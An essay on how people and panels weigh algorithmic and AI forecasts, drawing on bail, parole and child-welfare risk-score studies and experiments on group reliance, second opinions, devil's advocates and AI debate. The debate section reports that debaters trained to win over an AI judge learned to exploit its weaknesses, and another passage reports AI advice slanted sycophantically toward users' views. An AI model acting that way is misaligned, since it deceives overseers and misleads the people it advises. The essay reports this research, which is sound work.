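Harford's claim that people lose something when they are given everything ready-made is better supported. The Irish members heard about 60 finished proposals and asked the experts what to recommend, while EDRC's members worked out what a better national diet would look like before they chose any cards. These were different people with different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. A fair test would give some groups a forecast straight away, ask others to make their own first, and compare how well each group used the machine's forecast.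 Even a flood panel with one evening could spend ten minutes writing down its own estimates before it looks at the 80%. The panel would then do some of the thinking that Harford values and start the record it needs to find out how much weight its own opinion deserves.

### Would people come if AI were involved?

As of early December 2026, no published case appears to exist of a citizens' assembly weighing a forecast from an AI system. Two projects dealt with AI but did not ask participants how far to believe a machine's prediction. The Odyssean Institute planned to finish a national assembly on AI in the UK in November, and its process began with human experts thinking about the risks of AI. In an experiment in Finland in the spring, about 400 university students discussed the use of AI in higher education, and some groups used AI to learn about the subject or to bring different viewpoints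 together.

The evidence about assemblies and AI forecasts is indirect. The assemblies described here mostly had human experts to question, while the people who followed bad AI advisers in the experiments by Jones, Wong and colleagues were deciding alone. An assembly with months to spend and a trained facilitator might reject a fluent but mistaken AI forecast, or might defer to it as the Irish members seem to have deferred to their experts. The evidence doesn't show which is more likely.

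AI may also affect who turns up. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in running a public discussion, such as summarising contributions or choosing participants. AI did the task in three randomly chosen descriptions, and humans did it in the other three. On a seven-point scale, people were 0.30 points less willing to take part when AI did the task, and they expected the discussion to be worse by about the same amount.

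The average effect on willingness to join is small, about 0.15 of a standard deviation, but it grows by 0.13 points for each point higher that a person rates the risks of AI. Someone two points more worried than average would be about 0.56 points less willing to join, and someone two points less worried than average would be only 0.04 points less willing. People minded AI summarising arguments, but were about as happy with AI as with humans for checking facts. Forecasting was not among the survey's 12 tasks, and a forecast that members can question may put people off less than a machine that runs the meeting.

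The survey asked about imaginary events, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch acknowledge that experience of real ones may soften people's views. They cite a 2024 study by Michael Tessler and colleagues in which people were more satisfied with AI than with human facilitators. But people decide whether to accept an invitation before they have that experience. If those most worried about AI decline, an assembly weighing a machine forecast will lose some of the members most likely to question it.

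Organisers already know how to correct for this kind of gap. Only 5.8% of the households that Climate Assembly UK wrote to replied positively, so it asked volunteers how concerned they were about climate change and chose members whose levels of concern matched the country's. It slightly over-represented people with little or no concern, because they were more likely to drop out. An assembly that expects to hear an AI forecast could ask volunteers about AI and select members in the same way.

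## What happens when risk scores reach people deciding real cases?

Judges, parole boards and child-welfare staff have used risk scores for years, so researchers can study how people respond to a machine forecast when somebody's liberty or safety depends on it. Most of these decision-makers are professionals, but few could audit the model behind a score. The scores have changed decisions less than either their supporters or critics tend to expect. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on courts and concluded that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

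### The outcomes nobody sees

It is hard to find out whether people who received a risk score would have made better decisions by following it. Suppose a parole board considers 100 prisoners and releases 60, and police later rearrest 12 of them, or 20%. If the board had instead released the 60 prisoners with the lowest risk scores, only 45 of them would have been people it actually released. Police rearrested 7 of those 45. The other 15 stayed in prison, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. The rearrest rate from following the score could be anywhere from 12%, if police would have rearrested none of the 15, to 37%, if they would have rearrested all of them.

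Researchers cannot observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They call this the selective labels problem, and it can prevent a study from reaching a conclusion. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large American city. When they allowed for every way the jailed defendants might have behaved if released, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

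An experiment can get round part of the problem by choosing at random which cases come with a score. Imagine two groups of 1,000 arrested people, where the judge sees scores only for the second group:

| | Without scores | With scores |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail | 700 | 720 |
| Of these, rearrested | 150 | 150 |
| Of these, not rearrested | 550 | 570 |

Because the groups were formed at random, about the same number of people in each would have stayed out of trouble if released without bail. The judge released 20 more of these people without bail when scores were available, and so demanded bail needlessly 20 fewer times. This holds even though nobody knows the total number of needless demands in either group.

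### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomized trial of risk scores from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At a first hearing, a court commissioner decides whether an arrested person must deposit money to be released (cash bail) or can go free without paying. In a random half of the hearings, the commissioner received the Public Safety Assessment. It uses age and criminal history to score, from 1 to 6, the risks of missing court and committing a new crime, and it flags a raised risk of violence. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail.

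*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 of these cases. The commissioner's decision matched the recommendation 76% of the time when the commissioner had seen it and 70% when they had not, so most of the agreement would have occurred without the score. Seeing the recommendation did not detectably reduce either needless bail or releases that ended badly. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found hints that the scores made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men. These effects would partly cancel out in an average.

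Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarize the trial's final report, which used more cases and a two-year follow-up, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They describe modest changes in decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% went free without bail when the commissioner had the score, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. Most of the difference was in bail of $500 or less. But 28% of people in the group with scores committed new offences, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not detectably change either.

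Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons. First, people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. Second, they estimate that the commissioner's bail decision would change the behavior of only about 5% of arrested people. If that is right, even a perfect forecast could not have achieved much.

The county planned to supply the scores in all eligible cases from January 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*), four years before the final report. Ben-Michael and colleagues published their comparison in a journal in September 2025, but it uses the same interim data and is not a second trial.

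### Aims that the score leaves out

Virginia gave judges risk scores for felony sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, though judges seemed to use the scores less over time. In the 2024 version of the paper, they detected no gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. These results are for the policy as a whole, so they do not depend on knowing how each prisoner would have behaved if free.

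*Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that the judges overrode the tool in 57% of cases where it recommended an alternative to prison and 27% of cases where it recommended against one. Many of these overrides followed a pattern, in particular leniency toward young defendants, whose youth raises their risk scores. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves a lighter sentence than a 40-year-old may agree entirely with the forecast. Counting such a decision as a prediction error would confuse the judge's estimate of the risk with the judge's view of what is fair.

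Judges sometimes depart from their normal practice for less respectable reasons, such as winning re-election. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before an election, bail judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

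Following advice can also protect a person from blame. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* describes a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. A recommendation to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks recommendations may work by changing the consequences for the judge, who is easier to blame for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm advised against it. A county that prints "move the residents" beside its 80% may therefore influence the flood panel in a way the number alone would not.

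### Forecasts for Pennsylvania's parole board

The most encouraging results come from a parole board. In *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions*, Berk (2016) evaluated a system that gave Pennsylvania's board forecasts of an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for another crime or no arrest. The system also labelled each forecast's reliability as low, medium or high, based on how consistently the model produced that forecast.

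In the second half of 2012, some forecasts were not ready in time for the hearing, mostly because of data delays. Which prisoners had a forecast was close to random, except that the system's operators gave priority to those convicted of violent crimes, so Berk examined that group separately. Among prisoners at their first parole review, the board released 58% when it had a forecast and 62% when it did not. Even when it had not seen the forecasts, the board tended to release prisoners with favourable ones, because its files contained much of the same information.

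Berk compared rearrests among 10,381 prisoners released before or after the forecasts became routine. The odds of an arrest under supervision, relative to no arrest, fell by 34% for violent crimes and 19% for other crimes. With starting arrest rates of 3.6% for violent crimes and 29% for other crimes, those reductions imply rates of about 2.5% and 25%.

Berk could see arrests only among people the board had released, so the improvement might reflect a more cautious board rather than a better-informed one. Caution alone is unlikely to explain it, because if the release rate fell by four points, as in the earlier comparison, nearly every additional prisoner kept inside would have to be someone who would have been arrested if released. The timing is a bigger worry, because any other change in parole supervision at around the same date would look like an effect of the forecasts. Berk knew of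 no such change, but he helped develop the forecasts, and a randomised trial by outsiders would be more convincing.

### When the screen showed the wrong score

A fault in a scoring tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to observe directly what people do when a score is wrong, which none of these studies can show. The county runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and a screener decides whether each call needs an investigation. Since August 2016, screeners have also seen a score from 1 to 20 that a model calculates from county records. The score reflects the chance that the county will later remove a child from home or receive another call about the child. If the removal score is 18 or more, the screen shows a "mandatory" label, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

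For a time, the software failed to retrieve some of the records and entered zeros instead. Most of the resulting scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate. Running this as an experiment would have been unethical, because it would have meant deliberately showing screeners false scores about children in danger.

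The test was simple. If screeners merely followed the screen, they would investigate the same share of calls showing a particular score, whether that score was right or wrong. They did not. These are the results for calls that showed a score between 11 and 15:

| | Share investigated | Share of investigations that led to services for the family |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score was higher | Almost 60% | More than half |
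| Shown score was correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

Screeners were especially good at finding the most serious cases. When a call should have carried the mandatory label, they investigated it at about the same rate whatever the screen showed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

They did less well when the score was too high. Outside the top range, they investigated calls with inflated scores about as often as calls with correct scores. In the top range, they investigated 66% of all calls with a mandatory label and 57% of those labeled by mistake. They dismissed the mistaken labels more often, but more than half of these families still had an investigation that the correct score would not have required.

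The screeners resisted the tool's errors but still paid attention to it. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but the mix of calls changed. Among calls whose correct score warranted the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Having other information protected the screeners. They had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still had the correct facts where the software had substituted zeros. They had also learned to judge calls before scores were introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether newer screeners, who have always had scores, would do as well. They also point out that the screen showed no reasons for the scores. Listing the facts behind each score might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded screeners that they no longer needed to check the records.

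A screener could resist an error in the score without noticing it, because someone who gives the call and the records a good deal of weight will investigate a frightening case even if the score is low. The same habit would offer little protection against a model that had the right facts but weighted them wrongly, because nothing in the records would look out of place. The selection problem also remains, because the figures on services cover only the families the county investigated.

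A human reviewer can catch a machine's errors, but only with separate information and the freedom to use it. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes American immigration officers who almost never overrode a tool's recommendation to detain someone, so their approval was hardly a check. They may have deferred to the tool because they lacked independence from their superiors.

### Do overrides make decisions worse?

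Judges usually followed the algorithm's recommendations in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied. The algorithm recommended detaining about 16% of defendants before trial and releasing the rest. Across 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

The researchers estimated how the detained defendants would have behaved by using the court's rota, which assigned judges almost at random within each shift. Judges therefore saw similar defendants, but some released little more than 70% of them and others more than 95%. The researchers plotted misconduct (missing court or a new arrest) against the release rate and extended the line to 100%, which gave an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have misbehaved if the court had released everyone. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score,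 then compared every judge with an algorithm that released the same share of people.

Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm, and about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of the judges would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random, but this estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

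The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did and had similar experience and politics, but fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) summarises a survey in which the better judges gave more importance to drug use and ability to pay bail, which the algorithm did not consider, while the weaker ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate for the unrelated defendants who came next fell by as much as 12 percentage points.

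These judges had little chance to learn anything that wasn't in the algorithm's data. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The Allegheny screeners, by contrast, had listened to the caller. An override is more likely to help when it rests on information the algorithm lacked, such as the farmer's fallen tree, than when the decider has only reread the data the algorithm used.

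The Dane County trial appears to contradict this, because Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the score alone would have been worse than leaving the decision to the commissioner. No hearing used the score alone, so they calculated the best and worst results it could have had, given the outcomes nobody saw. Even with that uncertainty, following the score clearly would have led to more needless bail. But it would also have meant requiring bail in about 36% of cases, compared with the commissioner's 25%, and a harsher rule usually leads to more needless bail. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate equal, so they tested how well the algorithm ranked people by risk. The Dane County comparison also tested the county's choice of cutoff for requiring bail.

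Whether the commissioner or the score decides better depends on how bad one considers each kind of mistake. For new crimes, the evidence favours the commissioner if a needless bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a new arrest. Below that ratio, the evidence does not settle which is better. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, a language model that is now old. Like the score, it was harsher than the commissioner.

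### From professionals to lay bodies

A lay body would probably be worse than the Allegheny screeners at resisting a wrong score, because its members have not spent years judging similar cases without a score. Jurors may instead disregard scores that are right, since they seem to give risk scores little weight. But a lay body such as a parole panel or a citizens' assembly has time to question people at length, and may learn things that a bail judge with five minutes and a printed report would not.

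A lay body will find it harder to tell whether its overrides are any good. The bail judges averaged about 600 cases each, enough for researchers to see that those who did well in the first half of the period tended to do well in the second. A jury decides one case, and a flood panel might override its system twice in a winter. The weaker judges were swayed by a violent crime in somebody else's case, and a flood panel may be swayed as easily if a neighbouring town has just flooded. The judges and the commissioner decided alone, whereas the shopkeeper and the nurse have seven colleagues who could talk them out of a bad override or join them in it.

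## Which forms of dissent help a group judge a machine forecast?

Group discussion does not by itself protect people from a bad forecast. In one direct comparison, groups followed an AI's wrong advice more often than people who decided alone. In experiments, several kinds of organised dissent have made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but the gains were mostly small, and some also led people to reject good advice.

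### What a group adds

A group can beat its members for two reasons. They may know different things, as when only one farmer has seen the fallen tree. Their errors also partly cancel when they average their estimates. Suppose each of the flood panel's nine members estimates how high the river will rise and is typically off by 20 cm. If their errors are unrelated, their average is typically off by about 7 cm. In general, for n people whose errors have a typical size s and a correlation r with one another, the average is typically off by

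s × √[(1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n]

With r = 0.5, this comes to about 15 cm, so nine such people are worth slightly less than two independent ones.

A forecast that everyone sees makes the members' errors more alike, because each of them takes on part of the machine's error. Suppose the machine is typically off by 10 cm. One member acting alone should give it a weight of 0.8, by the formula for the optimal weight. But if all nine do this and then average their answers, the panel is typically off by about 8 cm, because averaging cannot cancel an error they share. They would do better to ignore the machine. They would do best to average their own estimates first and then give the machine a weight of about 0.3, which reduces the typical error to 5.5 cm.

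Members of a real group watch the same river and hear the same weather bulletin, so their errors are usually correlated. If that correlation, r, is 0.5, the best weight for the machine rises to about 0.7, and the group loses little accuracy by copying the machine closely. The more independent the members are, the more accuracy the group loses when they see the forecast before making their own estimates.

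Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, asked 326 American online workers to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Some worked alone, and others worked in groups of two or three that had to agree by chat. Everyone saw the predictions of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that was right in 57% of the cases used.

| | Individuals | Groups |
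|---|---|---|
| Followed the tool when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected the tool when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Made the correct prediction | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Groups followed the tool more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and with a tool this weak the gains and losses nearly cancelled. If groups and individuals kept following and rejecting advice at the rates seen in the experiment, groups would be more accurate with any tool that is right more than about 54% of the time. The experiment therefore gives more reason to worry about groups with poor tools than about groups in general.

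More worryingly, some groups in the chat logs opened their discussion with the tool's prediction, and some used it to end an argument. "Since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine," one member wrote. A group that settles a disagreement this way ignores what it might have learned from it. Groups did have some advantages over individuals. They were more confident when they rightly overruled the tool, and their accuracy differed by only 2 percentage points between Black and white defendants, compared with 14 for individuals. Groups whose members judged cases in different ways relied on the tool less, but were no more accurate.

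Professionals may do better. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, suggests that deciding in teams may have contributed to the algorithm's success, though the experiment could not directly compare teams with individuals.

### Writing down estimates first

The simplest way to protect members' independence is to have each write down a probability and a reason before seeing the forecast. The chair then reveals the forecast, reads out the estimates without names, and asks whoever is furthest from the rest to explain. After the discussion, everyone privately writes a second estimate, and the panel takes the median of these estimates.

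Suppose the system gives 15% one night. Eight members write figures between 5% and 25%, and the farmer who saw the tree writes 70%. The others will almost certainly notice from the farmer's slip of paper that the farmer knows something. In an open discussion that began with the 15%, the farmer might have said nothing. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed in 1985 that groups tend to discuss what everybody knows and neglect facts that only one member has.

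Most of the direct evidence on AI advice comes from studies of individuals. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of making people think before they took an AI's advice, including making them decide first. Together, the three methods reduced over-reliance, but people disliked the designs that worked best.

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied nine teams of experienced players in a trivia tournament. Each team agreed on a guess, saw the answers and explanations of two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first guesses were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%, while an AI picked at random was right 59% of the time. The teams kept 98% of their correct guesses. Because every team guessed before seeing the AI answers, we cannot tell from the tournament how much guessing first contributed to their success.

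It does show how a team can hold on to a wrong first guess. Overall, teams that began with a wrong answer seldom rejected a correct one from an AI. But when one AI repeated the team's mistake and the other gave the right answer, teams rejected the right answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Some of it may have been reasonable, since a team that agrees with one AI has two opinions against one, and the figure counts only the cases in which those two were wrong. A flood panel that wrote down 30% and then heard 35% from one system and 80% from another would be similarly tempted to dismiss the 80%.

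A small experiment suggests panel members should write down their own estimates before seeing the forecast, but should not agree on a verdict until they have seen it. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, gave teams of four students 19 logic puzzles and a simulated AI that was right on 13. Every student first answered alone. Some teams then discussed the puzzle before seeing the AI's answer, and others saw the answer first. The teams that talked first followed fewer of the AI's mistakes but rejected more of its good advice. They got 75% of the puzzles right, compared with 79% for the others. That gap is weak evidence because there were so few teams. The teams that talked first also had only one minute to consider the AI's answer, while the others had two.

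Members have to make their estimates before they get any AI advice, including advice they get at home. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that AI advice made different people's choices converge, even though the AI slanted its information towards what each person already thought. Convergence can be a good sign if the advice was informative, but once nine members have each asked a chatbot about the river, their opinions are no longer independent.

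Writing estimates down takes a few minutes and can be a little embarrassing. It also gives people a figure to defend, which could worsen their tendency to adjust too little in response to good advice.

### Second opinions

A panel can also ask another person for a second opinion. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested this with 428 people, who judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI that was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. Some participants also saw another person's judgment on every review. When that second person usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points, but under-reliance rose by about 6.

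Lu and colleagues found no detectable change in overall accuracy when people saw a second opinion. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the reviews, so the fall in over-reliance raised overall accuracy by about 3 points. It was right on the other three quarters, where the rise in under-reliance lowered overall accuracy by about 4.6 points. On these figures, always showing a second opinion would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about two thirds of the time. In a second experiment, telling people that the second opinion came from another AI instead of a person made little difference.

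One remedy is to let people ask for a second opinion when they want one. In a third experiment, with 336 people, only about a third of those given this option ever used it. Lu and colleagues took the 31 people who asked for a second opinion and whose second adviser usually agreed with the AI, and matched them with similar people who had no such option. Those 31 followed wrong advice 47% of the time, compared with 61% for their matches, and did not reject noticeably more good advice.

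This evidence is encouraging but weak. The gain in accuracy, from 69% to 73%, could be due to chance, and people who ask for a second opinion may already be more careful. Those whose second adviser usually disagreed with the AI rejected more good advice. Among everyone who could ask for a second opinion, under-reliance on the AI rose and over-reliance did not detectably fall. People were only slightly more likely to ask when the AI was wrong, so they had little idea of when they needed help.

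### Several models, one opinion

AI forecasts are cheap, so a council may buy five of them, but the extra forecasts help only if they don't all make the same mistakes. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. With five advisers, the majority is right 84% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, however many advisers there are.

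Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each 70% accurate, on questions such as whether a defendant would reoffend. People did better with three advisers than with one, but five gave no further improvement. When the advisers agreed strongly, people followed them too readily. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people. These results may overstate the benefit of AI panels, because the researchers deliberately chose models that differed in their individual predictions.

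Language models often make the same mistakes. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 of them and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company were especially similar, but the larger and more accurate models tended to share errors even across companies. The models are trained on much of the same text, and on the night of a forecast they may also use the same news and weather bulletin.

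Letting the models talk to one another does not help much. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found that deliberation among three copies of one model was no more accurate than pooling their separate estimates. Groups of models from different companies became slightly more accurate by deliberating.

The earlier calculation about the panel's members also applies to forecasts, so five forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. A panel that sees five figures near 80% may still feel five times as sure as if it had seen one. In the trivia tournament, teams rarely gave up a correct answer for a wrong one, but they did so more than 10% of the time when both AIs gave the same wrong answer. Agreement between the AIs was still a good sign on the whole that their answer was right, perhaps because different people had built them.

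A flood panel would probably get a better second forecast from a hydrologist's model that uses its own gauge than from another chatbot, even if the hydrologist's model is somewhat less accurate.

### Devil's advocates

Groups sometimes appoint a member to argue against the leading view, but everyone knows that person is acting. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that someone who really disagrees stimulates more original thinking in a group than someone playing the part. The role can also be uncomfortable to play.

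An AI system can play devil's advocate without risking anyone's standing in the group. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 120 groups of two or three people, who predicted reoffending. Members made their own predictions, saw a risk tool's prediction, discussed the case by chat and voted. In some groups, the language model GPT-3.5 argued against either the tool or the group's majority. It either asked three questions at the start or kept replying throughout.

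Only the version that argued against the tool and kept replying clearly improved accuracy, by about 0.14 of a standard deviation (p = 0.047). With four versions to test, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 0.05 threshold by luck is almost one in five, so somebody should repeat the experiment before a council buys such a system.

The advocate was also least dependable in the cases where the groups most needed help. The researchers had deliberately trained the risk tool without Black defendants who had few previous offences, and it was right about only 37.5% of such defendants. The advocate did not reliably improve results in these cases. It had the tool's predictions but no information about what was missing from the training data, so it had no particular reason to object more strongly to these predictions than to others. A flood panel's advocate would likewise need to be told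 if the forecasting system's training data included no cases of a tree lying across the river.

Groups with this advocate wrote about 200 more words in their discussions. They were the most accurate groups, but their members rated their own performance lowest and thought less of their teammates' contributions. Some people also got tired of the advocate when it repeated itself.

### Two AI systems before a lay judge

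In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who could not have worked out the answer alone picks the winner. Irving and colleagues hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose.

The best-known results on AI debate date from 2024. Akbir Khan and colleagues had people answer questions about stories that only the AI debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the stories, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weaker AI models as judges and found that when the debaters had no private text to quote, debate did not consistently beat having the judges answer directly. Checkable quotations may therefore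 explain much of the success in Khan's study.

Later studies tested whether debate can correct people who start out wrong. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged claims about COVID-19 about 10 percentage points more accurately after an AI debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges began with a false belief. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one, in three short turns each.

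Human judges chose the true statement 41% of the time before a debate and 58% afterwards. Those who questioned a single AI, which argued for one side, went from 51% to 49%. Debate was the better format, but its judges ended only eight percentage points above chance. Combining several judges in a weighted vote did better, raising accuracy from 46% to 65%.

AI judges were less dependable. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also cite work in which debaters trained to win over an AI judge learned to exploit its weaknesses. Even when short of time, a council should not hand the judging to another machine.

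None of these experiments asked judges for the probability of a future event. In a debate on Thursday about whether the river will flood, neither side is correct yet. The nearest equivalent would have one system argue that the chance of a flood is above the panel's threshold for acting, and the other argue that it is below. Researchers could then compare the members' Brier scores before and after many such debates. Until someone runs that test, the panel should give most credit to arguments that cite something it can check, such as a gauge reading.

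### Questioning human experts together

Courts have long relied on opposing experts to expose weak evidence. In Levett and Kovera's mock trial, an opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of both good and bad science. One reason may be that jurors usually hear the two experts separately, answering lawyers' questions, and have to match up the arguments themselves.

Australian courts developed an alternative, concurrent evidence, also known as "hot-tubbing". The experts meet beforehand and write down where they agree and disagree. They then give evidence side by side, and the judge leads the discussion while each expert is free to question the other. English civil courts have had rules for this since 2013. Hazel Genn's evaluation of a pilot in Manchester found that judges liked the method and thought it saved time. But the pilot covered few cases, and the judges' approval does not show that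 their decisions were more accurate. A confident expert can also dominate the session. The method needs a chair who has read the reports.

The joint statement may be the most useful part for a lay body. The company's engineer and an independent hydrologist might agree that the gauge is working and the rainfall forecast is sound, but disagree about whether the fallen tree will raise the water by 10 cm or 40 cm. The panel still can't audit the system, but it can now focus its questions on the tree's effect.

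A court can instead appoint its own expert. Federal judges in the United States have this power but seldom use it. In a 1993 report, Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging found that only about a fifth of the judges they surveyed had ever done so. Those judges reported that the outcome was nearly always consistent with the expert's evidence. A neutral expert removes the suspicion that somebody has paid for the answer. But if everyone defers to that expert, the panel again relies on one source it cannot check.

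### Publishing a minority report

Dissent can help even when it loses the vote. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer, and they went along with it 37% of the time. When one other person answered correctly, they conformed about a quarter as often. A member who knows that the panel will publish minority views has less reason to give in, and the panel has less need to use the machine as a tiebreaker.

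In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of about 20 voters studies a proposed law, and the official voters' pamphlet prints its findings with the main arguments for and against. John Gastil and colleagues found that voters who read these statements learned more about the proposal. This is evidence that published disagreement can inform outsiders, but it is still an open question whether it improves the judgment of the people who write it.

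Some bodies cannot publish dissent. English law, for example, forbids jurors to disclose their deliberations. A parole panel member may fear being blamed by name for opposing or supporting a release. An unsigned minority report would reduce that fear, but on a panel of three its author would be fairly easy to guess.

### The danger of false balance

An appointed dissenter will dissent whether or not there is a good case for it. In 2016, Derek Koehler showed people how many experts had taken each side of a question. Those who also read a comment from each side thought the experts were more divided than did those who saw only the numbers. Dissent did similar harm in the second-opinion experiments, where people who saw a judgment that contradicted correct advice became less likely to follow that advice.

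Language models make this problem worse because they can write a fluent case against any forecast. Suppose the system's 80% forecast is calibrated and an advocate argues for 20%. A panel that averages the two ends at 50%, and its expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.25.

The panel should ask a dissenter for a probability and a reason it can check. The objection that "the model could be wrong" applies to every forecast and should count for nothing. A dissenter who says "I say 30%, because the reservoir has been holding back water since noon" gives the panel a fact to check by telephone and the county a number to score. One dry Saturday would not prove the dissenter right. If the system's 80% is right on such nights, its expected Brier score is 0.16 and the dissenter's is 0.41, where lower is better, and about 20 disagreements of that size would usually be enough to reveal the difference.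 The county should leave an appointed devil's advocate's arguments out of the scoring, because the advocate may not believe them.

Scoring works only where outcomes are known. It could also discourage the farmer, who may be right about the tree and still get a bad score for that night. The county should therefore record separately whether the stated reason was true. Even a parole board can do this, for example by checking whether the dissenting member was right that the risk score included someone else's conviction.
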